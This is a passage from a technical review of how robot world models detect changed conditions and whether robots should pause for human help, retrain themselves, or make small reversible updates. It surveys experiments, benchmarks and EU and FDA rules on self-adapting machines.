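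Neither check uses prediction error, because the program never compares a predicted future with what happens next. The alarm can therefore come before anything has gone wrong, whereas a 16-step prediction-error monitor has to wait for the outcome. But the checks can also miss faults. If a motor weakens, the world model will keep predicting futures in which the motor works, and those may look normal. A prediction-error alarm could catch that fault, so the two kinds of monitor would probably work well together.

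Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on two simulated and two real tasks, with an operator watching throughout the first round. They compared their method with ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that calls for help when several copies of the policy disagree or when the estimated chance of success is low. They kept the number of interventions about the same for both methods. The next table gives the success rate of the operator and robot together in the later rounds.

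| Task | Round 2 | Round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5% | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2% | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 83.5% | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0% | 82.9% | 70.0% |

In a separate test, an operator watched every step and intervened freely, and the researchers compared those interventions with the monitor's alarms. Of the time steps that either the operator or the monitor marked as dangerous, both marked only 21% to 32%. The three rival methods did worse, at 20% or less. One of them measured how badly a network reconstructed the camera image. It often missed failures because a part that has just missed its hole looks much like one that has gone in. An alarm based on errors in predicted images might miss them for the same reason.

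The second system, Sirius-Fleet, extends the idea to several robots and many tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained its world model once, froze it, and retrained only the policy and the alarms after each round (*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, 2024). Freezing the model keeps the alarms' reference fixed while the policy changes. Check-VLA, one of the run-time checks in the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), also uses a frozen model.

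In tests on 12 simulated kitchen tasks and 10 real ones, Sirius-Fleet started from 50 demonstrations per task and collected 100 runs per task in each round. Over three rounds, the policy's success rate without operators' help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real arm. With help, the rate stayed above 95% in both. Sirius-Fleet also automatically relaxes its limit for unfamiliar states on tasks where operators intervene less. This saves work, but it changes part of the safety system without anyone's approval.

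Both papers state that their results apply to slow tasks, in which an operator can easily correct a mistake. The first study used one operator per task and the second used five, all with the same model of robot arm. The results show that people can work with world models in this way, but they don't show that the method would help a robot that might fall over.

### What happens when a robot pauses

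Even a temporary stop can help. The benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests policies on simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Some of its tests change the conditions while the arm is moving, for example by relocating the target object or blocking the camera. Across 17 policies, these changes lowered the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points.

The benchmark paper compares four responses to such a change for five of the policies. "Continue" lets the policy carry on. "Hold" pauses the arm. "Retry" replays the actions recorded during a run in which nothing changed, and "reset" returns the arm to its pose before the disturbance. All figures are success rates in percent.

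| Policy | No change | Continue | Hold | Retry | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 64.6 | 48.9 | 23.8 | 33.0 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 73.8 | 92.7 | 49.7 | 74.5 |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3 | 61.6 | 89.7 | 44.8 | 62.5 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 70.1 | 94.4 | 49.2 | 69.7 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 72.2 | 98.2 | 49.2 | 74.7 |

For four of the five policies, holding recovered nearly all of the lost success. Some of the disturbances were temporary and may have passed while the arm waited. The pause must also have helped with lasting changes, such as a relocated object, because for Cosmos Policy the gain was slightly larger than the loss. Perhaps a policy copes better once the scene has stopped moving. However, OpenVLA-OFT did worse after a pause, so developers have to test stopping with their own policy rather than assume it is harmless.

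Retry lowered the average success rate of every policy, probably because a recording doesn't reflect what has changed. Reset harmed OpenVLA-OFT and made little difference to the other policies. Fallbacks like EWAM's may have similar problems, because returning an arm to an earlier position doesn't put the objects around it back.

The comparison favours stopping, but it gives less support for having people make the change. The four policies recovered with their old parameters, so nobody needed to retrain them in these tests. The tests also made stopping easy. The benchmark applied each response only after a real change, so no false alarm ever stopped the arm, and an arm can stop above a table without falling.

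### When stopping is dangerous or nobody can help

Defenders of stopping can argue for a controlled move into a safe state, such as landing a drone or having a walking robot sit down. An abrupt stop can be dangerous, since a drone that cuts its motors falls and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may topple onto someone. The fallback has less to do than the main controller because it only has to work for a few seconds instead of an hour, so engineers can test it over a much wider range of conditions.

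This answer only partly works, because the fallback has to control the same body, which may be damaged. A landing program written for four working rotors may crash a drone that has lost one. Engineers can design and test fallbacks for the faults they anticipate, but the alarm exists largely to catch unexpected ones. For those, adapting in flight might be safer, if the controller can adapt before the drone hits the ground.

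Human takeover has a similar weakness. Kobayashi (2025), in *CubeDAgger*, points out that switching between a policy and an expert works for static tasks, but that in fast ones the two may be at different points in the movement. The commands then change suddenly at the switch, and the robot can lose its balance. CubeDAgger instead combines several candidate actions into one command. A real robot using this method learned a scooping task from 30 minutes of interaction with a human expert.

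Stopping the robot also requires people to be available to check it. The previous section estimated that a three-sigma limit would give the model car about six separate false alarms an hour. If an operator needs two minutes to check each one, five cars would keep that operator busy full-time even when nothing was wrong. Stopping at every alarm is practical only with a much better alarm, or with an automatic check that resolves most cases before an operator is called.

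The burden on people can be modest for tasks that robots already do fairly well. In a 14-minute session with four of Recova's robot stations running at once, the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes. People were in control for about six of the 56 combined station minutes (11%), not counting the time they spent watching.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) objects that learning from expert corrections usually requires teleoperators to stay on hand. Its method starts with human supervision, then uses cloud computers to train a shared policy on the experience of up to 96 robots. This removes the need for new human corrections, but training still happens off the individual robot. In principle, developers could test each new version before sending it to the fleet, so the cautious approach doesn't require a human teacher as long as someone still approves the release.

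Some robots can't get help quickly. A planetary rover's operators, for example, are many minutes away by radio, but the rover can often stand still and wait for them. For a robot that can neither wait nor reach anyone, the cautious approach provides little beyond a good fallback.

### What the law requires

The legal rules mostly favour testing before release, but none of the main ones outright bans learning during operation. They differ in which robots they cover, and several of the European rules had not taken effect by December 2026.

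The European Union regulates factory arms and legged robots as machinery. The Machinery Directive of 2006, which has no specific rules on machine learning, applies until the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The new regulation permits "self-evolving" behaviour within limits. Manufacturers must define the limits of each safety function in their risk assessment. The regulation forbids any change to settings or rules, including one the machine makes while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

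Some of the regulation's other requirements resemble the steps that the cautious view recommends. Software that performs a safety function must allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep those data for a year. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely or send it to a safe position. An independent body must assess self-evolving machine learning that performs a safety function, so the manufacturer's own declaration isn't enough. The regulation exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories and leaves aircraft largely to aviation law.

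How strictly the rules treat a self-adapting system depends largely on whether it counts as a safety function. For the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed that term to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant only for automation or better performance. If regulators read the Machinery Regulation the same way, ANYmal's walking controller would probably not be a safety function, while a monitor that halts the robot when prediction error rises probably would. The strictest rules would then apply to a monitor that adapts itself, and a manufacturer might have more freedom to let the gait adapt. The ban on hazardous changes would still apply to the gait, because a robot that falls can hurt someone.

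The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has two provisions on systems that continue to learn after release, but both apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A robot that learned to avoid using its weak leg would have this problem, since it would collect less and less data about the leg. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the rules, after any substantial modification, except for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

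Neither provision applied to robots in practice in December 2026. In July the European Union postponed the high-risk requirements because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. If a type and model of system is already on the market by the relevant date, manufacturers can keep selling it without meeting the requirements unless its design changes significantly. This gives them another reason not to change a controller after release.

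The same amendment took machinery out of the act's direct high-risk regime. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, machinery manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the part of the act that contains Article 15, but Article 43 is not among the provisions listed.

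Factory robots should therefore be subject to a rule on feedback loops, but they won't automatically get the AI Act's exemption for planned changes. The Machinery Regulation has a partial equivalent, which counts a modification as substantial only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A surgical robot that is a high-risk medical device remains under the AI Act, including Article 43(4).

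Aviation is more restrictive. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper with guidance on machine learning, limited to models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. The paper gives manufacturers no accepted way to show that an aircraft that learns in flight is safe. It isn't a law and doesn't ban such learning, but approval depends on that evidence, so the effect is close to a ban for aircraft and for large or high-risk drones that need certification. The 600-gram quadcopter from the broomstick experiment would normally fall into the "open" category, which requires no prior approval of the flight.

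The July amendment also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in aircraft. The Commission does not have to apply those requirements, and aviation keeps its own approval system.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the most room for change, though only in medical devices, such as surgical robots and powered exoskeletons. In 2022, Congress authorized it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one. FDA guidance covers changes made automatically by software as well as those made by people, and it allows updates to differ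 from one device to another.

These plans are the best legal argument against insisting that people make every change. Under both Article 43(4) and the FDA's rules, a regulator can approve a process of change in advance, without reviewing each set of parameters it produces. A plan might let an exoskeleton adjust its assistance to a patient's gait within fixed force limits, run an automatic test before using each update, and restore the old settings if the test fails.

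Defenders of the cautious view can accept such a plan because testing still comes first and people still set the limits. The plan works best for changes that someone can describe beforehand, but an alarm for unfamiliar conditions often signals a change that nobody has described. Domberg and Schildbach's self-adapting robot would be hard to fit into one because any large enough prediction error starts its fine-tuning, whatever the cause.

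## The case for letting the robot retrain itself

Domberg and Schildbach start from the premise that no training set covers everything. A robot with frozen parameters that meets a new condition will probably keep making the same mistakes until someone intervenes. If the robot can retrain, it can learn from the data it collects in that condition, which its original training lacked.

Some robots also break down where no mechanic can reach them, such as a spacecraft with failed thrusters or a rover with damaged wheels. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) argue that these robots should adapt the controller they have, because training a new one from scratch would take too much time and radio bandwidth.

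### Surprise as a signal to learn

Domberg and Schildbach took the idea for their method from biology. They cite theories in which animals have an internal model that tracks how familiar a situation is, and that lets them switch from using what they know to learning something new when the situation is unfamiliar.

Some experiments support this. Völter, Tomašić and colleagues (2023), in *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events*, describe a study by Stahl and Feigenson in which 11-month-old infants watched objects that seemed to do impossible things. Afterwards the infants explored those objects more than objects that had behaved normally, and were more likely to learn something new about them. Völter and colleagues found a similar effect in dogs, which looked longer when a ball rolled behind a narrow pole and didn't come out the other side. In a version with real objects, the dogs also explored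 the object more after it had disappeared.

Psychologists often describe such learning with a simple rule, which *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives as follows:

```
new belief = old belief + learning rate × prediction error
```

The learning rate should be low when the environment is noisy but stable, because most errors are then noise, and high when the environment is changing quickly. Domberg and Schildbach's robot in effect has a learning rate of zero until the alarm and DreamerV3's usual rate after it.

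The analogy explains where the method came from, but it is loose and isn't evidence that the method works. Stahl and Feigenson's infants banged an object that had seemed to pass through a wall, and dropped one that had seemed to float. In a follow-up study, infants explored less if an experimenter showed them a hidden hole that explained the trick, so they seem to have been looking for a cause. Domberg and Schildbach's program retrains without identifying the cause, and does so in the same way for a worn motor as for a slippery floor.

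*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), which Domberg and Schildbach cite, rewards an agent for reaching situations it can predict. This taught a simulated humanoid to avoid falling without any other reward, but an ANYmal with a weak leg might earn the most reward by lying still. Domberg and Schildbach use surprise only to decide when training starts, and the task reward still determines what the robot learns.

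### From the alarm to new parameters

The method combines the prediction-error monitor with DreamerV3's ordinary training:

1. Developers train DreamerV3 on the original task until its performance levels off. They then deploy the policy and the world model together.
2. The monitor checks the 15-step predictions and signals a change when the observation error or the reward error passes its three-sigma limit.
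3. The program starts filling a new replay buffer, the store of recorded experience that DreamerV3 trains on. It leaves out everything from before the change.
4. The robot keeps working. The world model trains on the new experience, and the policy trains on trajectories that the updated world model imagines.
5. Fine-tuning stops when the reward, the prediction errors and several training signals have settled.

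Discarding the old data doesn't erase what the robot has learned, because the networks keep their parameters. Further training uses only new data, and at first there is very little of it. One minute after the alarm, the model car's buffer would hold only 1,200 steps. DreamerV3 gets more training from these steps by reusing them. Domberg and Schildbach set its train ratio to 16, so training replays about 16 recorded steps for every new one, and each replayed step can start an imagined trajectory. The model has 12 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

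The robot makes mistakes on real hardware while it collects this data. An engineer could avoid that by retraining ANYmal in a simulator, but would first have to find out what had changed. Data from the real robot already includes the effects of the fault, even if nobody knows what the fault is.

Domberg and Schildbach justify the three-sigma trigger by noting that both errors stay largely flat once the world model is fully trained. They don't report a false-alarm rate. The earlier estimate for the model car was about six separate false alarms an hour. The car's shortest fine-tuning phase lasted about eight minutes, so six phases of that length would take up about 50 minutes of every hour. Phases triggered by false alarms might be shorter, since nothing would need to change, but this depends on how quickly the program detects that training has finished.

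### Deciding when to stop

A human expert watching a training run looks for curves that have reached a good level and stayed there. Domberg and Schildbach want the program to make the same judgement, so a single good reading isn't enough. They use the following signals.

| Signal | What it measures | Sign that training has finished |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | How well the robot does its task | Returns to about its earlier level and stays there |
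| Observation and reward errors | How well the world model predicts 15 steps ahead | Return to about their earlier levels |
| Dynamics loss | How far the predicted latent state is from the encoder's | Falls, then stays stable |
| Advantage magnitude | How much better the chosen actions turn out than the critic expected | Settles at a low level |
| Value loss | How badly the critic estimates future reward | Fluctuates around a constant level |

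DreamerV3 already computes the last three during training, so they require no extra computation. The dynamics loss is the quantity A from the KL test, averaged over replayed experience. Advantage magnitude shows whether the policy is still finding better actions. If an imagined trajectory earns a return of 12 and the critic predicted 10, the advantage is 2, and training makes the actions that led to that return more likely. As the critic learns to predict 12, the advantage shrinks.

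No single signal is sufficient because the world model and the policy depend on each other. The policy may stop improving because the world model can't yet represent the harder situations, and start improving again once it can. The world model may also appear to have finished, only for the policy to try a new movement that the model predicts badly. Domberg and Schildbach therefore look for all the signals to settle together, though they give no numerical limits for this. (Whether a robot can judge its own progress reliably in this way is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

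### Tests on Walker and ANYmal

The first test used the simulated Walker. At step 5,000, Domberg and Schildbach halved the gear ratio of one randomly chosen joint. Walker kept losing its balance, the reward dropped and the reward error rose, which triggered fine-tuning. Over ten runs, most of the signals were heading back to their old values within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. Walker was on its feet again, but it earned slightly less reward than before because it still tripped occasionally. The observation error continued to vary widely between runs. Some joints matter much more than others, so in some runs Walker was barely affected and in others it could hardly walk.

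ANYmal's weak leg was a harder test. The averages cover nine runs, with the fault at step 9,000. The robots needed about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, to walk steadily again. The last of them finished fine-tuning 17,000 steps after the fault, at step 26,000. By then the dynamics loss had dropped below its pre-fault level, perhaps because the new buffer held a narrower range of movements than the original training data. The value loss stayed high for most of the period and began to fall only after the policy and the world model had settled.

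Domberg and Schildbach write that their method recognised the ANYmal fault as a significant drop in reward. The trigger responds to errors in predicted reward rather than to the drop itself, but these errors would rise if reward fell unexpectedly. So in this test, the prediction of joint angles and body speed was not the decisive signal. A much simpler monitor that tracked only reward might also have caught the fault.

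They also show a failed run, in which the signals never settled and fine-tuning eventually ended. They present this as evidence that the program can detect whether fine-tuning has worked, and the curves do look clearly different, but one failed run is very little to base a stopping rule on. They also don't give a failure rate or explain what state the robot was left in. On a real ANYmal, the program would need to restore the old parameters or switch to a fallback such as sitting down.

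The speed of recovery is the best evidence for this approach. ANYmal's 5,000 steps of retraining are only 0.02% of its original training, so most of what the networks had learned about walking was evidently still useful. The paper has no control runs in which the robot kept its old parameters after the fault, so it can't show exactly how much of the recovery came from retraining. Orsula and colleagues included such a control in their simulated tests of damaged space robots, and the frozen policies failed badly on all three tasks.

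### The model car and the socks

The third test used the real model car, whose controller had trained for 10 million steps in simulation. At step 10,000, Domberg and Schildbach moved the controller from the simulated car to the real one in their laboratory. The observation error surged at once and the reward fell soon after. The car drove jerkily, often came too close to the walls, and crashed.

Over the next 10,000 steps, about eight minutes, its driving became stable. It then spent most of the remaining time getting faster. By around step 40,000, it had little left to gain from speed alone. The advantage magnitude then rose slightly as the policy began to take corners more tightly and steer more smoothly. Shortly after step 50,000, the reward reached about the level it had in simulation, and fine-tuning stopped. The process took a little over half an hour of driving. The observation error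 never returned to its old level, probably because the real car differs from the simulated one in ways nobody had modelled.

This shows the method can work on a real robot, at least one that can withstand hitting a wall. It is a weaker test of how the method handles unforeseen change, because engineers know when they move a controller from simulation to reality and could start the fine-tuning themselves.

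The socks were closer to a real surprise. Domberg and Schildbach put them on at around step 52,000, right after the first adaptation finished. The reward fell by about a fifth, while the averaged observation error barely changed, although its standard deviation increased. After about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the car had learned to drive slightly slower, a sensible response to a slippery road that nobody had programmed. It no longer slipped, but it earned slightly less reward as a result of the lower speed.

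Checking each sensor variable separately would have revealed the spike in the rate-of-turn error that averaging hid. But each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the limits would have to be higher.

The first adaptation took about 40,000 steps and the second about 10,000. Domberg and Schildbach infer that the time needed is proportional to the size of the change, and see no fundamental reason the method couldn't adapt to any change, given enough time and a suitable learning algorithm. Two adaptations of one car can't establish that. The time also depends on when the program stops training. In the first adaptation, the car was driving stably after 10,000 steps, and the other 30,000 mostly made it faster.

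### How much supervision remains

Domberg and Schildbach write that their program can judge convergence "without external supervision and domain knowledge". Nobody has to watch the robot or approve the result, but people still wrote the reward, chose the signals and decided what counts as convergence. Later in the paper, they recommend task-specific acceptance limits, such as whether the robot can keep its balance, and setting these requires domain knowledge. They also suggest that a language model might judge harder cases.

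The reward is the most demanding part, because the robot has to measure it during operation. A simulator has exact values for the speed and position of everything in it, but a real robot has only its sensors, which the fault may also affect. For example, if the model car measured its speed from the rotation of its rear wheels, then with socks on them it could earn a high reward by spinning the wheels without moving forward.

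Orsula and colleagues regard the difficulty of measuring reward outside a simulator as the main obstacle to retraining in space. Their example is a robot that digs up lunar soil. A simulator can calculate the robot's reward from the positions and speeds of millions of particles, but on the Moon it would be hard to measure even how much soil the robot had dug.

Their solution is to freeze the reward predictor that DreamerV3 learned in simulation, along with the encoder and decoder, and retrain only the parts that predict how the latent state changes. The policy then trains in imagination on the frozen predictor's rewards. If the encoder still encodes a rover's position and speed correctly, the predictor should still give them the right reward, even though a locked wheel has changed how the rover reaches them. Freezing the predictor also avoids having to rescore stored experience when a learned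 reward changes, a practical problem described in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026).

Orsula and colleagues tested this in simulation on a rover with one wheel locked, a spacecraft that had lost three of its twelve thrusters, and a robot arm whose screwdriver was bent by 15 degrees. Each had 60 minutes to adapt. Robots that received the true reward recovered quickly and came close to the level of a controller trained from scratch on the damaged machine. Robots that used the frozen predictor improved less at first, and then their performance became unstable and declined, especially for the spacecraft and the arm. Orsula and colleagues think continued training gradually changed the meaning of the latent states, so the frozen predictor no longer fitted them.

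Retraining depends on a good reward signal, which is hardest to get in the remote places where the argument for retraining is strongest. Computing power is also a problem. Orsula and colleagues used a training ratio of 2,048, compared with Domberg and Schildbach's 16, and say their training needs far more computing power than computers built for space can supply.

### The inspection robot and the rover

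Domberg and Schildbach think some robots should limit how long they adapt. They imagine a four-legged inspection robot that damages a joint inside an industrial plant. It should learn just enough to limp to a safe place, then stop and wait for a mechanic, because further experiments could worsen the damage or endanger nearby equipment. This is fairly close to the cautious view, except that the robot retrains itself to reach the place where it stops.

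Their second example is a rover stuck on another planet. They argue that it has to keep adapting, even if this strains the machine, because it can't rely on outside help. The risk is easier to accept because the rover may be lost without adapting, and nobody is nearby to be injured.

The case is less clear for real rovers, because their operators can help remotely. Curiosity's wheels wore out faster than expected, and in 2017 NASA uploaded software that adjusts the speed of each wheel to the terrain. The case for retraining is stronger when a rover can't wait for such a fix, for instance because it is slowly sinking or its solar panels are in shadow, and when the operators can't reproduce the problem on Earth.

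The two robots could run the same program with different stopping rules. The inspection robot might fine-tune until it can walk 50 metres without falling, and the rover until its reward stops rising. Someone has to choose the rule before deployment, but the right choice depends on where the robot is when the fault occurs. The inspection robot might need a different rule on a staircase than in an empty corridor.

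### Forgetting on purpose

Domberg and Schildbach deliberately let their robot lose old skills, which most researchers in continual reinforcement learning, the study of agents that keep learning, try to prevent. They assume that anything about a robot's surroundings can change, and that new facts may contradict old ones. If the car had kept training on data from before the socks, it might have taken corners too fast for longer. They accept that their robot will relearn slowly when an old condition returns. When developers expect changes to recur, Domberg and Schildbach recommend training on all the conditions in advance.

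*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) tested this choice directly. Yang trained DreamerV3 on Walker and then either doubled gravity or halved motor strength. One copy of the agent kept all its old data and continued training. Another kept only its 10,000 most recent steps, so new experience soon replaced the old. A third kept its encoder and policy but started a new dynamics model, much as da Silva and colleagues' program starts a new predictor. The table gives the average return per episode over three runs, which was roughly 900 before the change.

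| Change | Frames after the change | Keep all data | Start a fresh model | Forget old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Forgetting old data was clearly better than keeping it all. The agent that kept its old data didn't recover at all, since its buffer still held about 150,000 steps from before the change. The fresh model eventually did about as well as the agent that forgot, but it performed badly at first because it had to relearn the dynamics from scratch. Even the best agent regained only about half of its earlier return in this time, so large changes can take much longer to learn than the two minutes Domberg and Schildbach's Walker needed for one weakened joint.

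In these comparisons, Yang triggered each response at the moment of the change. In a separate experiment with doubled gravity, a cumulative-sum test on the dynamics loss detected the change automatically within 200 to 1,000 frames. It raised no false alarms before the change in any of three runs, and the agent recovered just as well.

A milder change gave the opposite result. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept its data returned to about 900, while the agent that forgot levelled off at about 716. Discarding the old data did harm because much of it was still valid. Walker also fell to its knees after a 50% rise in Domberg and Schildbach's 2025 experiment, so a change can make a robot fall and still leave much of its old data useful.

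This counts against always discarding old data. The socks reduced the car's reward by only a fifth, so it might have adapted better if it had kept the data from its earlier laps, though nobody has tested this. Yang suggests making the amount of forgetting depend on the size of the change, which the alarm could help estimate.

### Keeping a model for each condition

If someone took the socks off again, Domberg and Schildbach's car would have to relearn that it can corner fast. Several earlier systems avoid this by keeping a separate model for each condition, as da Silva and colleagues did in 2006.

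*Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that uses a set of predictors called experts. Each expert is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from stored examples and estimates its own uncertainty. At every step, the program assigns the latest observation to the expert that fits it best, favoring the one it used at the previous step. If none fits, it creates a new expert. It later merges experts whose predictions are nearly the same.

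In one test, the program had to swing up a pole on a cart while the pole's length and mass changed without warning. It needed about 600 data points to learn each version, while a neural network needed around 1,500. The reward fluctuated after each new change, while the new expert was still learning, but when an old version returned, the program switched back to the right expert and adapted quickly. The computation a Gaussian process requires rises with the cube of the number of stored examples, so the program has to discard most of them, and the method becomes impractical for robots with many sensors.

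Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018), in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, use neural networks instead. Their method, MOLe, starts every new model from parameters trained to adapt quickly. They tested it on a simulated six-legged crawler whose legs alternated between normal and crippled every 500 steps. A single model that kept updating got worse at normal walking in the second and third normal stretches, because it had fitted itself to the crippled legs in between. MOLe got better with both normal and crippled legs. In a longer test that included turns, the two methods were within 10% of each other in the first stretch of normal walking, but by the last stretch the single model was far behind.

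The continually updated model did well when a fault was permanent, the situation Domberg and Schildbach mostly have in mind, so these results don't show that a single model is always worse. MOLe also depends on preparation, since its crawler had trained with randomly crippled joints. Without the special starting parameters, updating a network during operation worked poorly when conditions kept changing.

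Domberg and Schildbach say that, to their knowledge, their method is the first fully automated one of its kind for continuous control with an open-ended set of changes. Xu and colleagues' earlier program also handled unannounced changes in continuous control without a fixed list of conditions. The main differences are that the newer method updates a single world model and policy and has a test for when to stop.

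A robot can also remember conditions without storing a complete model for each one. In *Library of Hands*, Ahmad, Ying and colleagues (2026) keep one frozen world model and store only a small correction for each set-up, such as a turned camera or a slower motor controller. The program needs fewer readings to recognise a returning set-up than it needed to identify it the first time. On three simulated tasks where set-ups changed and came back, the method raised a planner's success rate from 28.6% to 62.3%. It works only for changes that amount to a different relation between commands and executed actions, so it can't replace retraining in general.

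Unlike these planners, a Dreamer robot would also have to store the policy that goes with each model. Two copies might be enough for the inspection robot. Until the mechanic replaces its damaged joint, the robot loses little by forgetting its old gait. The healthy joint will then be unfamiliar to the adapted model, but a saved copy of the original parameters would let the robot walk normally at once, without relearning its gait inside the plant.

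## The case for small updates, limited in scope or erased after each task

Changing a robot's parameters carries less risk if it can always return to a saved copy of the originals. AdaJEPA and papers on several related methods build on this, arguing that every executed action supplies a training example without manual labeling, because the sensors record the real outcome for comparison with the world model's prediction. A frozen model doesn't learn from these examples. But a handful of examples from one task is weak evidence about anything else, so each change should be small and easy to undo.

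These small updates use the prediction error as the training signal, so the robot doesn't have to measure its reward, which Orsula and colleagues found very hard outside a simulator. The methods also use planners, so a correction to the world model changes the robot's actions without retraining a policy.

### One task with AdaJEPA

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, start from a JEPA world model and a picture of the goal, such as a block in its final position. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state, g. Each task then runs as follows:

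1. **Plan.** The planner chooses the sequence of 25 actions whose predicted latent states come closest to g.
2. **Execute.** The robot carries out only the first five actions, known as a chunk.
3. **Compare.** The encoder turns the new camera image into a latent state, and the program measures how far the prediction was from it.
4. **Adapt.** The program takes one small training step to reduce the average error over the five most recent chunks.
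5. **Replan.** The planner starts again from the new state with the updated model, up to 20 times.
6. **Restore.** The next task begins with the original parameters and no stored data.

The training step is ordinary gradient descent on the prediction error:

```
Loss          L = average of ‖f(zᵢ, aᵢ) − zᵢ₊₁‖² over recent chunks
Update        parameters ← parameters − learning rate × gradient of L
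```

Here f is the predictor, and zᵢ and zᵢ₊₁ are the latent states before and after the chunk aᵢ. The step changes only the last block of the predictor and the last stage of the encoder. It treats zᵢ₊₁ as a fixed target, which helps stop the encoder from giving every image the same latent state. It uses the learning rates from the original training and adds only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) keeps this loop but also includes the planner's own distance to the goal in the loss.

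### What AdaJEPA gains

In the main test, PushObj, a simulated disc pushes a block into position. Wang and colleagues trained the model on four block shapes. Adaptation raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points on those shapes and nearly doubled it on three new ones.

In a simulated maze with changed physics, the gains were smaller because the frozen model already did well. With a planner that samples its candidates at random, success rose from 82.0% to 86.7% when the moving object had a fifth of its normal mass, and from 76.0% to 78.7% with 20 times the normal damping. In mazes with new layouts, success rose from 49.3% to 55.3% when the program updated the predictor's last block, and to 70.7% when it updated the first block instead. The best block to update therefore depends on what has changed, which the robot doesn't know in advance.

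Adaptation also made up for scarce training data. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single shape succeeded in 28.1% of tasks when frozen and 60.8% when it adapted. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many recordings succeeded in 43.5%.

AdaJEPA updates after every chunk without checking whether conditions have changed. Its gains on familiar shapes show that much of what it corrects is ordinary inaccuracy in the original model rather than the effect of distribution shift. This approach avoids having to choose a threshold, but the robot's parameters change during every task.

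A small update also can't supply something the encoder never learned. When the movable block was red instead of grey, AdaJEPA helped little, probably because the model used colour to tell the block from a fixed marker. *Sandwich-Residuals* (Soni, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same colour change. The frozen model succeeded 14.0% of the time, and two versions of AdaJEPA succeeded 11.2% and 10.0% of the time.

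### Limiting which parts can change

Each AdaJEPA update is a single step and none lasts beyond the task, but the updates change between 3.7 and 9.9 million parameters, by Soni and colleagues' count. Their own method leaves every original parameter unchanged and trains small blocks added before and after the predictor. These blocks adjust the incoming latent state and command and the outgoing prediction. They have almost no effect at the start of a task, and removing them restores the original model exactly. They contain 99,520 parameters, 1% to 3% of the number AdaJEPA changes.

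Over 21 simulated conditions, the frozen model succeeded in 49.2% of tasks, the added blocks raised this to 65.0%, and the better version of AdaJEPA reached 68.2%. The blocks did best when the physics changed a lot. With 50 times the normal damping, they reached 66.0%, compared with 59.2% for the better version of AdaJEPA and 46.4% for the frozen model. On a simulated arm moving a cube, their gain over the frozen model was only 1.3 points, which is within the noise. The blocks also save less computation than their size suggests, because the training signal must still pass back through the whole predictor.

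An update can also be limited to one part of the model, chosen by its function. In *Simulation Distillation* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026), Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues train a world model in simulation, then freeze its encoder, reward predictor and value function, which estimates long-term reward. They update only the part that predicts how actions change the latent state, using data from the real robot. They reason that a peg close to its hole is a good sign both in simulation and in reality, but the exact movement a command produces differs between the two.

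Their method, SimDist, is the only one of these methods with extensive tests on real robots. An arm inserted pegs and screwed on table legs, and a four-legged robot walked over memory foam and, with slippery plastic on its feet, up Teflon-covered slopes. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as the best rival method. On a recording of a slope walk that was not used in training, retraining cut the model's average prediction loss from 0.076 to 0.019. The retrained model correctly predicted that a front foot would slip, where the original had predicted that it would grip.

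Levy and colleagues also tested removing these limits. When they let the encoder change, the arm could no longer insert the peg at all, because the frozen reward and value functions received codes they had never trained on. Letting the value function change caused catastrophic forgetting. However, the limits also restrict improvement, which stops once the frozen value function can no longer distinguish a good attempt from a better one.

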